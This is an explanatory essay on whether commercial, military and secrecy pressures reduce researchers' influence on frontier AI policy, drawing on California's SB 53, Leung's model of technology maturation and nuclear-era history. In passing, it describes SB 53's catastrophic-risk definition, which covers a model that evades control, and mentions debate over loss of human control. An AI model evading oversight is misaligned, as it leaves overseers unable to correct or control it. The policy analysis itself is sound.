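# How commercial pressure, military interest and secrecy affect researchers' influence on frontier AI policy

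## What counts as researchers' influence on policy?

The people who develop a powerful technology are often among the first to see how it could do harm, and many of them have tried to shape the rules for it. Nuclear physicists, geneticists and cryptographers did this in the twentieth century. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers do it today by advising governments, signing open letters, turning down some kinds of work and testing models for dangerous abilities. Many people suspect that such efforts weaken once a technology is worth a lot of money, armed forces want it, and companies or states keep its details secret. Whether that is true depends partly on history and partly on what counts as influence.

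### Basic terms

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses or, in a looser sense, both beneficial and harmful ones. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also served peaceful purposes. Export law kept the civil-military meaning. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, the EU's list of controlled items includes nuclear materials, lasers, computers and telecommunications. Research ethicists worry more about well-meant work that others could use to cause harm, and *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the literature uses "dual use" for both problems. AI is dual-use in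 both senses, and so are camera drones. DJI, the leading manufacturer, officially opposes any weaponisation of its products, but armed forces have flown them on a massive scale in Ukraine.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. For its 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UK government defined frontier models as those that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones, a definition that moves as models improve. Legislators usually want a fixed threshold. California's covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model to pass it, in February 2025, according to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. She sees no strong technical basis for the number and cites a projection that more than 200 models will exceed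 it by 2030. The EU sets a lower threshold, 10^25, but lets a developer argue that its model is less capable than the leading ones. The threshold determines which companies must comply, so researchers may try to influence the definition too.

The technical community consists of people with practical expertise in a technology, whether they work in universities, companies, government or non-profits. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, also includes campaigners. The AI and robotics researchers who signed a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, about 4,500 by the time he wrote, are one visible part of this community.

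Safety-focused policy covers laws, rules and binding company commitments meant to prevent severe harm, even if they slow development or reduce profit. One example is California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and limit "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over a billion dollars of damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and within 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger.

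### Responsibility without control

A worried researcher can try to influence policy or simply be careful about her own work. Much advice has recommended the latter. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked researchers to take the dual-use nature of their work seriously and to let the possibility of misuse affect what they study.

*From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that researchers, however conscientious, frequently lack the institutional means to affect how others deploy their work, and that this limits them more than a lack of awareness does. The paper calls this mismatch between ethical responsibility and practical control the "dual-use agency gap". It attributes the gap to "epistemic distance", the growing separation between where AI research is done and where it is used. A university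 group may publish a method for tracking objects in video, a company may build it into a general product, and a contractor may adapt that product for surveillance. Neither the company nor the contractor has to ask the original group, or even tell it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) makes the related point that when armed forces draw on public cloud computing, general-purpose models and civilian research staff, technical personnel may contribute to military systems without knowing it. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, likewise thinks that a focus on researchers' intentions misses how responsibility spreads across the research system.

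The case against the gap rests on the scarcity of technical talent. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argues that technical staff hold more power than chief executives at the leading companies, because so few people can extend what a model can do. One technologist told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That is an anecdote, and he concedes that executives control the training budgets and that staff who resign are replaced. He also means a different kind of control from the one the defenders of the gap discuss. An engineer may well influence her employer's next decision while having no say over a method she published three years ago.

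Some proposals try to narrow the gap. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes that AI conferences ask authors to name foreseeable military applications and attach conditions of use to their papers. According to the paper, universities that license technology on such terms would probably lose revenue and have to take on the work of monitoring. Such conditions have little effect unless someone can enforce them, so researchers would still depend on company rules and law.

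### Five channels

Official advice is the most direct way for researchers to influence policy. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members from academia, civil society and industry, and Belfield reports that Commissioner Margrethe Vestager strongly indicated that EU regulation would build on its work. But governments choose their advisers and can decline to act on the advice.

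Researchers can also impose rules on themselves. Several thousand signed the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, a statement on how to develop AI safely and for general benefit. Such rules don't require legislation, but they bind only the people who accept them.

Researchers can put pressure on decision-makers by refusing to work or by resigning. In April 2018 some 50 researchers announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) over a centre it ran with an arms company, Hanwha Systems, and KAIST soon stated that it would not work on autonomous weapons. The tactic works best when the researchers are hard to replace.

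Researchers who issue a public warning bypass their employer and the ministry to address voters and the press. They can reach many people this way, but the warning gives them no role in drafting any policy that follows.

Lastly, researchers influence policy by producing evidence that regulators need. Officials can hardly write rules about dangerous capabilities that nobody has measured. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed that the US Congress appoint a coordinator to receive reports of such capabilities and pass them to the agencies able to prepare defences. Producing such evidence usually requires access to the models, so a researcher who resigns to warn the public may lose the ability to supply it.

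In political science, *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) gives a comparable list: direct lobbying, campaigns aimed at public opinion, efforts to affect who holds office, and "structural power", the influence business has simply because governments fear it will invest elsewhere. AI staff have a small degree of structural power when their employer fears they will leave.

### Four stages

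Researchers can influence what gets discussed, what a proposed rule says, whether it is adopted, and whether it is enforced. Frontier AI law in California has passed through all four stages. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, an earlier bill from 2024, SB 1047, was intended to prevent catastrophic harms that many experts had warned about. The experts' concern had therefore reached both the agenda and the text of a bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and then convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. SB 53 attempted to carry out the group's recommendations. The analysis describes it as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

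Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. California's Attorney General enforces it through civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Outsiders still can't easily judge how well this works, because the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, allows companies to redact published documents to protect trade secrets or national security, and does not require the first anonymised summary of incidents until January 2027.

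Success at one stage does not ensure success at the next, because different people decide at each and have different things to lose. A legislator risks little by raising a danger, whereas a governor who signs a bill answers for its effect on the state's economy, and an agency that enforces it needs staff and information. Opponents who ignored the debate may also start fighting a bill when it nears signature. The campaign against autonomous weapons got its subject onto the agenda of a United Nations arms-control forum in 2013, within months of its launch, but by Belfield's account in 2020 there was still no ban.

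Observers can also underestimate influence. Dür imagines a European directive that passes with hardly any lobbying because interest groups shaped the proposal before the Commission published it and had nothing left to ask for. An observer might wrongly conclude that the groups had no effect on it.

### Would the decision have been different?

Researchers influenced a policy decision if it would have been different had they done nothing. A decision that matches their wishes is not enough to show influence, because officials may already have wanted the same thing, a scandal may have changed public opinion, or a stronger ally may have brought it about.

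Dür describes a simpler measure, which two political scientists, Schneider and Baltz, applied to EU legislative proposals. They took the distance between a group's ideal policy and a government ministry's first position, then subtracted the distance between that ideal and the final position. A positive number means that policy moved the group's way. The counterfactual test replaces the first position with the outcome that would have come about without the group. Writing p for the group's ideal, s for the starting position, f for the final one and c for the counterfactual one:

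movement = |p − s| − |p − f|

influence = |p − c| − |p − f|

The two can even have opposite signs. Suppose researchers want a rule with a strictness of 10 and the first draft has a strictness of 6 (the numbers are invented).

| Case | Final rule (f) | Rule without the researchers (c) | Movement | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scandal makes politicians tighten the draft anyway | 9 | 9 | +3 | 0 |
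| Companies lobby to weaken the draft and researchers resist | 4 | 2 | −2 | +2 |

A defeat is weak evidence that experts had no influence, because the researchers in the bottom row had influence even though they lost ground. Those in the top row appear to have won, although they changed nothing.

Nobody can observe influence directly, so scholars reconstruct it by process-tracing. They follow a decision step by step, from what a group wanted and whom it met to how officials responded, and check rival explanations. Dür thinks this method tends to underestimate influence, because a gap in the record looks like an absence of effect, while comparing a group's wishes with outcomes tends to overestimate it. He recommends combining the two methods. Secrecy adds to the difficulty because closed meetings hide both influence and the lack of it. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), a survey of interest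 group leaders in eight European polities, notes that little is known about how often groups get what they want without lobbying for it.

Asking well-placed observers who has influence is easier, but Dür warns that their answers may repeat common beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful. He cites a US project on 98 policy issues in which a group's financial resources were a weak predictor of success and business did only slightly better than other groups. Those findings concern lobbying in general and predate frontier AI, but they are a reason not to assume who has influence over AI policy.

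SB 53 illustrates the test. The law's findings cite the working group's report, which is better evidence of influence than a match between advice and outcome. But the findings also note that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and a governor who had just rejected a stricter bill might have signed a transparency law like this even without the report. The KAIST boycott raises a similar doubt. If the institute had never planned to build autonomous weapons, the boycotters obtained a public assurance but did not change its research.

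### Influence and safety

None of this measures whether a decision made anyone safer. Researchers disagree about what the dangers are. Boulanin and colleagues report that some prominent figures consider a loss of human control over AI increasingly plausible, while many others in the field find it highly implausible and a distraction from more urgent risks. They cannot all be right, so a camp that gains influence may be mistaken. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe a related tension between "AI safety" and "AI ethics" researchers. Such disputes can reduce both sides' influence. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, fear that policymakers will treat a divided field as a set of interest groups instead of an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts with shared beliefs and policy goals.

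Some researchers campaign against regulation, and a scientist who persuades a governor to veto a safety bill has had as much influence as one who persuades him to sign it. A rule can also fail to achieve its purpose after it is adopted. Maldonado points out that developers can derive a smaller model from a large one and keep much of its behaviour using a fraction of the computing power, which could leave a risky model below a legal threshold.

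Jade Leung has proposed a model of how researchers' influence declines as a technology matures, and three conditions might contribute to that decline. Commercial value gives companies a reason to resist rules that would slow them down, although it also makes scarce staff expensive to lose. Military interest may shift decisions to officials who prioritize an advantage over rival states. Trade secrecy and government classification may deny outside experts the facts they need to give advice or make a warning credible.

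## Why might that influence shrink as a technology matures?

In *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, an Oxford doctoral thesis in international relations, Leung (2019) predicted that researchers would lose political power. By then, protests by staff at AI companies had led some observers to think that researchers were gaining it. Leung based her prediction on the history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States.

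She calls all three strategic general purpose technologies, meaning that they have uses across much of the economy, could earn their developers very large profits and substantially affect national security. A technology can affect security, and so involve the state, either because armed forces can use it or because it could cause harm through misuse, accidents or slower changes such as an erosion of strategic stability.

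### Three actors and four factors

Leung's model has three actors. The state (the national government) wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from the technology's risks. Firms want profit and care about military uses mainly as a market. Researchers want to do research, out of a mix of ambition, financial interest and curiosity, and generally expect to do it openly. She assumes that these goals stay the same as the technology matures. Each actor's ability to achieve them does change, and it depends on four factors.

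Research and development (R&D) funding comes from the state and firms, and researchers need it, so they have to accept the conditions attached. The state, firms and researchers all have some innovation capacity, which is the ability to advance the technology. Only the state can change the legislative environment, meaning the rules on developing and using the technology. Public concern restrains governments, which answer to voters, and firms, which need customers and employees. Researchers can draw on public concern because they loosely represent the public's interest in knowledge.

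The table gives each factor's role for each actor and how its importance changes over time.

| Factor | State | Firms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D funding | Resource, shrinking | Resource, growing | Constraint, unchanged |
| Innovation capacity | Resource, shrinking | Resource, growing | Resource, shrinking |
| Legislative environment | Resource, growing | Constraint, growing | Constraint, growing |
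| Public concern | Constraint, growing | Constraint, growing | Resource, unchanged |

Firms gain on two factors and lose on two. Researchers lose on two and gain on none.

### Three phases

In the first phase, "emergence and promise", a cluster of discoveries opens up a new field, but nobody knows which products will come of it, so most private investors stay away. The state tolerates more risk, so it pays universities and government laboratories to do the early work. Researchers need this money, but they also have leverage, because officials lack the expertise to do all the research themselves and have few other ways to get the technology.

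"Commercialisation and proliferation" begins once profits look likely. Researchers file more patents, the first companies appear and private capital arrives. Researchers now rely less on the state, whose grants come with legal restrictions, but company money tends to limit basic research and open publication. The most valuable work also shifts from making the original discovery, which a university laboratory may do best, to turning it into something people will buy, which firms usually do better. As firms grow, they accumulate infrastructure and proprietary technology that help them make the next advance. The state falls behind because it moves slowly and has less capital to invest. Meanwhile, other countries develop the technology, armed forces see it work in combat, and people begin to worry about misuse.

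In the last phase, "consolidation and contestation", a few firms dominate the market and their conflicts with the state intensify. The phase typically starts with an accident or a case of misuse that frightens the public and gives politicians a reason to regulate. Politicians can now write rules for specific products and institutions. The state depends on firms for the most advanced technology but wants to stop them from supplying its adversaries. It needs independent researchers less than before, and has more reason to restrict what they publish and with whom they work. Researchers lose leverage because their expertise is no longer the main thing in short supply and because the law restricts them more.

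Leung's treatment of public concern is hard to reconcile with the rest of this account. She expects public concern to restrain governments and firms more and more, and researchers to channel it in disputes with firms over ethics. Researchers should gain from that, yet she treats its value to them as constant.

### The aerospace case

Leung dates the first phase of space technology from the Soviet launch of the Sputnik 1 satellite in October 1957 to the end of the Cold War in 1991. American rocket research had depended on defence money since the 1940s, when the California Institute of Technology ran extensive programmes for the military. Researchers at the RAND Corporation predicted in 1946 that satellites would have great military value, and Leung credits a later RAND report with directly prompting the Air Force to set out plans in 1955 for the first American strategic satellite. But RAND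 was advising the Air Force on how to get stronger, so its success is little evidence that researchers could have persuaded the Air Force to hold back.

Scientists also took part in diplomacy. In 1962 Hugh Dryden of NASA, the US civilian space agency, and the Soviet academician Anatoliy Blagonravov negotiated an agreement to cooperate on satellite communications, weather research and surveys of the Earth's magnetic field. Both governments formalised the agreement, but such efforts failed without political support. Arnold Frutkin, who handled NASA's international affairs, thought scientists faced with a national need had mostly behaved like other patriotic citizens.

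Firms entered earlier than the model predicts. In 1959 the major telecommunications companies invested more in space research than NASA did.

The second phase lasted from 1992 to 2000. The US government cut its space budgets after the Cold War, and companies looked for other customers. In 1996 commercial revenue from space exceeded government revenue for the first time, by 53% to 47%. The armed forces also wanted the technology more, because satellites had proved useful in the 1991 Gulf War.

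These interests conflicted over exports. In 1996, after years of industry lobbying, the Clinton administration made it easier to export commercial satellites. Two years later, news broke that the Justice Department was investigating two American firms, Loral and Hughes, which had shared with Chinese counterparts their findings on why a Chinese rocket had exploded. Congress saw a threat to national security and put satellites back under the State Department's stricter controls, and the new rules treated even academic research on satellites as munitions. American companies' share of the world market in satellite components fell from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999, though part of that fall may predate the rules, which Congress passed in late 1998. Loral paid $20 million and Hughes $32 million to settle, although Leung notes that the investigations had not conclusively proved the government's case.

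After 2001 the US government relied even more on private companies. NASA awarded contracts worth over $8.2 billion for commercial crew development and transport, and commercial satellites came to supply about 80% of the US military's capacity for communications and image transmission. China replaced the Soviet Union as the main rival, and in 2011 Congress barred NASA from starting bilateral cooperation with it. American and Chinese space scientists still met at international conferences, but Leung regards these contacts as political tools for "nominal cooperation".

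She concludes that researchers played a minor role throughout, since most identified with the agency or company that employed them. That makes aerospace a weak example of decline, because researchers had little independent influence to lose. She also judges that state efforts to stop researchers from spreading knowledge were irrelevant in this case, which is hard to reconcile with rules that classed academic research as munitions.

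### Where history departed from the model

The shift in funding is the best-supported part of the model. Private money replaced public money in all three cases, though less dramatically in cryptography, where early research was cheap. Firms also took over most of the innovation, and legislation tightened. The evidence on public concern was inconclusive, and Leung says she has little confidence in that part of the model. She offers three explanations for where the cases differed from the model.

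One factor is whether a technology began in defence or in civilian life. Space technology and cryptography mattered to the American security establishment from the start, so the state put military strength and risk reduction ahead of economic growth. Biotechnology grew out of openly conducted public research, and officials at first valued it mainly for its economic promise. She thinks it plausible that governments restrict technologies with military origins more readily, but says she cannot test this robustly with her cases.

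Another factor is how much the state buys. Aerospace firms, including newer ones such as SpaceX, have relied on government contracts, which gave the state unusual power over them. The public also expected them to serve the state and seldom objected when they did. Biotechnology and cryptography firms earned little from government. Frontier AI companies also have mostly private customers, so in this respect they are more like cryptography firms than aerospace firms.

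Lastly, the public does not hold all firms to the same standard. Apple and Google responded to public anger about surveillance, while less visible infrastructure companies gave user data to the National Security Agency. If that pattern holds, AI researchers can expect much more public support against a well-known consumer brand than against a little-known defence contractor. Researchers also criticised firms inconsistently. They did not clash with firms over ethics in aerospace or cryptography, and in biotechnology they clashed mainly over patents and openness.

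### Predictions for AI

Leung's first prediction is that the state will control AI more tightly, particularly through export controls. She rejects the common view that AI firms are too powerful to regulate. The controls would also affect researchers, because in her model governments restrict the movement of knowledge and talent as well as products.

She also expects the industry to split between firms that refuse to work with the state on ethical grounds and firms that sell to it willingly and face little backlash. Google staff had recently shown that conflict over such work was possible by protesting against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

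Finally, she predicts that researchers' political influence will shrink, despite what the staff protests seemed to show. Regulation could still increase, because a government can pass strict laws to keep AI away from a rival state while ignoring researchers who want limits on what domestic companies build. Export controls are therefore poor evidence that safety advocates have gained influence, even when they support the controls.

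Leung acknowledges that her evidence is limited. When she wrote, she thought AI was too new to analyze meaningfully without historical comparisons, and very few technologies are comparable.

### Two other accounts of expert influence

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas introduced the theory of epistemic communities to international relations. According to Leung's summary, these networks of experts owe their authority to a reputation for impartiality. They matter most when an issue is politically important and uncertain, and technical information can resolve some of the uncertainty. Officials who do not know what a policy would do turn to experts who might know. Later scholars added that the experts need access to decision-makers and that their influence depends on the stage of the debate. Under this theory, their influence can therefore rise or fall at any point in a technology's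 life.

Stix and Maas describe how scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and built links with American officials and Soviet scientists. They credit this community with helping to bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The scientists gained influence despite intense military interest in the technology, although the gain was not permanent, since the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, had a bitter public dispute in 2003 that reduced their field to a caricature, and Stix and Maas think they missed a chance to promote responsible development. Leung's four factors don't account for whether a field is united or divided.

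Like Leung, Stix and Maas expect researchers to lose influence over time. They write of a "closing window of opportunity" in AI policy, because public perceptions and the interests of powerful groups become harder to change. They recommend that researchers cooperate while the window is open. If Leung is right, cooperation might help for a while, but it would not stop money and innovation from moving to firms.

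She finds Haas's theory incomplete because it treats researchers as impartial advisers and leaves out their economic interests and relations with employers. Haydn Belfield's 2020 study of activism by the AI community addressed part of this gap by combining Haas's theory with research on how workers organise and bargain. Belfield attributed the community's successes to a coherent shared culture and to high demand for scarce AI talent. Commercial growth could therefore increase researchers' influence as long as companies compete to hire them.

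Neither Haas nor Belfield set out forecasts in the form below, but their accounts imply different effects on researchers' influence.

| Development | Leung | Haas | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms make large profits and compete for scarce staff | Falls | Little change while officials still trust the experts | Rises |
| Experts quarrel in public about the dangers | Little direct effect | Falls | Falls |
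| Research settles the main technical uncertainties | Falls as product development takes over | Falls | Little direct effect |
| Universities train enough people to fill the vacancies | Little direct effect | Little direct effect | Falls |

The top row matters most for frontier AI, where profits and salaries have grown together. All three accounts could be partly right, since they emphasise different channels of influence. For example, engineers who are hard to replace might stop a project inside their company in the same year that academics fail to get a clause into a bill.

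### How far to trust the model

Leung defines researchers as people who do research in academic and non-profit institutions. But she acknowledges that many AI researchers work for firms, and her prediction of decline refers to protests by company employees. Suppose a professor leaves her university for an AI company. Under the model's definitions, innovation capacity has moved from researchers to firms. But the professor keeps her expertise and may now talk every day to the people who decide what the company builds, although her new employer can also restrict what she publishes. Whether her influence has risen or fallen depends on the decision, and cannot be determined from the model. Leung's prediction of decline is more convincing for academics than for company staff.

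Research may also stay valuable for longer than the model implies. Leung herself argues that general purpose technologies keep researchers involved for a long time, because they constantly open up new applications that need early-stage work. If progress in AI still depends on new ideas, researchers will lose leverage more slowly than in a field where the remaining work is mostly engineering.

Her evidence comes entirely from the United States because it led the world in these industries for much of the twentieth century. She therefore cannot show how a different political system would change the outcome. There is a hint in the aerospace chapter that it would, since Soviet scientists had less power than American scientists to signal cooperation on their government's behalf, even though both worked on the same technology during the same rivalry.

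Another problem is that the model measures funding, innovation capacity, law and public concern, which affect researchers' means of influence but are not the same as influence. People with dwindling resources can still sway a decision when officials are undecided.

The model's fit with the cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. Leung built the model from existing scholarship and "general intuition", then refined it as she studied the cases. She drew her explanations for the departures from the same three histories. This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, and she discloses it, but a model adjusted to fit three cases will fit them fairly well. Events in AI since 2019 are a fairer test because she made her predictions beforehand. Nuclear technology is another, because its history did not shape the model. She considered it as a case and rated both its economic value and its security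 relevance as high, but left it out because it has few general uses.

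## When did nuclear scientists shape policy, and when were they overruled?

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case of military interest and government secrecy, but a poorer test of commercial value. A 1946 American law gave the government a monopoly on the materials needed for a chain reaction. *We've Been Here Before*, by Aidinoff and Kaiser, notes that the law effectively kept private companies out of nuclear power until Congress amended it in 1954. Scientists therefore dealt mostly with officials and generals. The scientists' success varied a good deal, and so did the number of people who could hear their arguments.

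| Episode | What the scientists wanted | Who could hear them | What was secret | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission research, 1939–40 | No publication of sensitive results | Physicists and journal editors | Nothing by law | Failure in 1939, success in 1940 |
| Use of the bomb, 1945 | A demonstration, or public surrender terms, first | A few officials | The whole project | Atomic attacks on two Japanese cities |
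| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Civilian control | Congress and the public | Technical data and some political opinions | A civilian agency with strict secrecy |
| Hydrogen bomb | No crash programme | Senior officials and the president | The advice and the technical case | The programme went ahead |
| Missile defence, to 1972 | Limits on both superpowers | Officials, the public and Soviet scientists | Weapons designs | A treaty |

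### Physicists start the secrecy themselves

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first signs of nuclear fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei and sustain a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his reaction would not work, suspected he wanted money, and considered secrecy foreign to science.

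After the discovery of fission, Szilard tried again in New York. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, that a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing by mid-March, just as German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers.

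Szilard and his friends had a fairly practical plan for keeping research secret. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date of each discovery but delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a competing group in Washington. Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that anyone could build the bomb or keep the secret.

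Joliot refused to join the pact in April, for several reasons according to Weart. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team did not believe that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. They also hoped to develop industrial nuclear power and feared that they would struggle to raise money if others published first. An American news release had also wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already announced the French result. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*. Weart's account is more convincing because he could draw on the cables and interviews with participants.

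The French laboratory then published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. The plan to withhold results failed because the other laboratories gained little by staying silent once one had published.

Szilard had more success in keeping research secret in 1940, though without the government's help. When he raised secrecy at an official meeting that April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on reactor design. That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The reactors they had in mind needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many, and carbon turned out to be suitable. Fermi lost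 his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret.

German scientists later measured the same quantity, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

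In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a result that pointed towards plutonium, apparently without seeing its connection to fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. By then, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was organising a National Research Council committee to review uranium papers before publication. Journal editors sent him manuscripts they had doubts about publishing, and he promised authors eventual credit with the original date. Smyth calls the scheme very successful and stresses that it was purely voluntary.

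The physicists who ran the effort to withhold fission papers wanted what Szilard had wanted a year earlier. But France was now collapsing, and Breit could write to editors as a member of the National Academy of Sciences. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. But according to Aidinoff and Kaiser, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that fission papers had become scarce in the *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation of their suspicions and pressed Soviet officials harder.

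The physicists found it harder to influence the government than to govern one another, even when they offered it a weapon. Pegram first contacted the US Navy in March 1939, and a letter signed by Albert Einstein reached President Roosevelt that autumn. The government provided the first money, $6,000, in February 1940. By November 1941 it had approved 16 uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars. It decided to expand the uranium work only in December 1941, after favourable reports from American and British scientists. Physicists had influenced that decision, but it took them almost three years, and Europe was at war for most of that time.

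### Secret advice on using the bomb

From 1942 the US Army ran the bomb programme as the Manhattan Project. Its commander, General Leslie Groves, imposed compartmentalisation, so each worker learned only what the job required. Germany's defeat in the spring of 1945 removed the reason many of the scientists had joined. Szilard, now chief physicist at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, took a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Byrnes refused to pass it to President Truman, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

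The Chicago scientists had one official route to the government. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist, sat on a scientific panel that advised the Interim Committee, the group considering atomic policy for the secretary of war. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, he briefed the laboratory's staff on 2 June because he thought scientists should take part in the decision. Seven of them, led by James Franck, finished a report nine days later.

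*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because scientists abroad already knew the basic facts and Soviet physicists could work out the rest. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The report concluded that lasting safety required an international agreement, and that a surprise attack on Japan could destroy the trust any agreement would need. It proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations, and left open its later use against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved.

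The Franck Report made a different argument for readers who thought an international agreement impossible. If an arms race was coming anyway, the United States should delay its start by giving other countries no proof that the bomb worked. That argument favored hiding the bomb, but the demonstration the report also proposed would have revealed it. The report gave officials two good reasons to hesitate before using the bomb, but no single policy that satisfied both.

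Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide falsely told him that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was out of town, so he presented it to an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that it ignored the lives the bomb might save. Four days later, Compton and the rest of the scientific panel, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, advised that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) did recommend telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before it was used.

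The government consulted four scientists about Hiroshima, all of whom disagreed with Franck. Secrecy kept outsiders from learning that scientists were divided and from judging who had the better case.

Szilard next organised a petition to Truman. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July and signed by Szilard and 69 others, asked him not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Szilard's first version had opposed any use. Officers at Oak Ridge, one of the project's other sites, stopped the petition from circulating because it implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapon, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to collect signatures. Many workers elsewhere could not have signed because they did not know they were building a bomb.

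According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves through Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. Groves held it until August, when Stimson was abroad with Truman. Stimson's assistant filed it as "Secret", and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

Secrecy clearly kept the petitioners from being heard, but whether it changed the decision is much less certain. Truman's own scientific advisers had already recommended military use. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, believed the military had made up its mind long before, in which case delivering the petition would have changed nothing.

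Several people suffered for signing Szilard's petition. On 4 July 1945, while Szilard was still circulating an earlier draft, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask whether Szilard had ever told him anything secret, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*. Groves found nothing he could use. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the lists were meant for administrative retaliation, though he has no document that states their purpose. Few signers kept working on weapons after the war. Many could not get security clearance, and others objected to the work on moral grounds.

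### Civilian control and "Restricted Data"

After Hiroshima the bomb's existence was no longer secret, and scientists could take their case to Congress and the newspapers. They opposed the May–Johnson bill, which critics saw as leaving the armed forces in control of atomic energy. Many scientists backed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon that put a civilian agency in charge. Younger researchers founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists to lobby for civilian control and nuclear disarmament.

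Classification, the government's legal restriction of information to people it has cleared, still hampered their campaign. In January 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, asked the Manhattan Project to release it. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) compares the original with the version the censors approved. They deleted a few references to thorium, which they had a technical reason to protect. But they also removed the warning that an unannounced attack might ruin the chance of an international agreement, and a sentence expressing fear that other nations would come to see the United States as a new Germany. Wellerstein finds it hard to avoid the conclusion that the reasons were mostly political, since Congress was debating the McMahon bill at the time.

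Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over from the War Department. Without the scientists' campaign, Congress might have adopted something like the competing bill. Aidinoff and Kaiser call the Act the scientists' major legislative victory.

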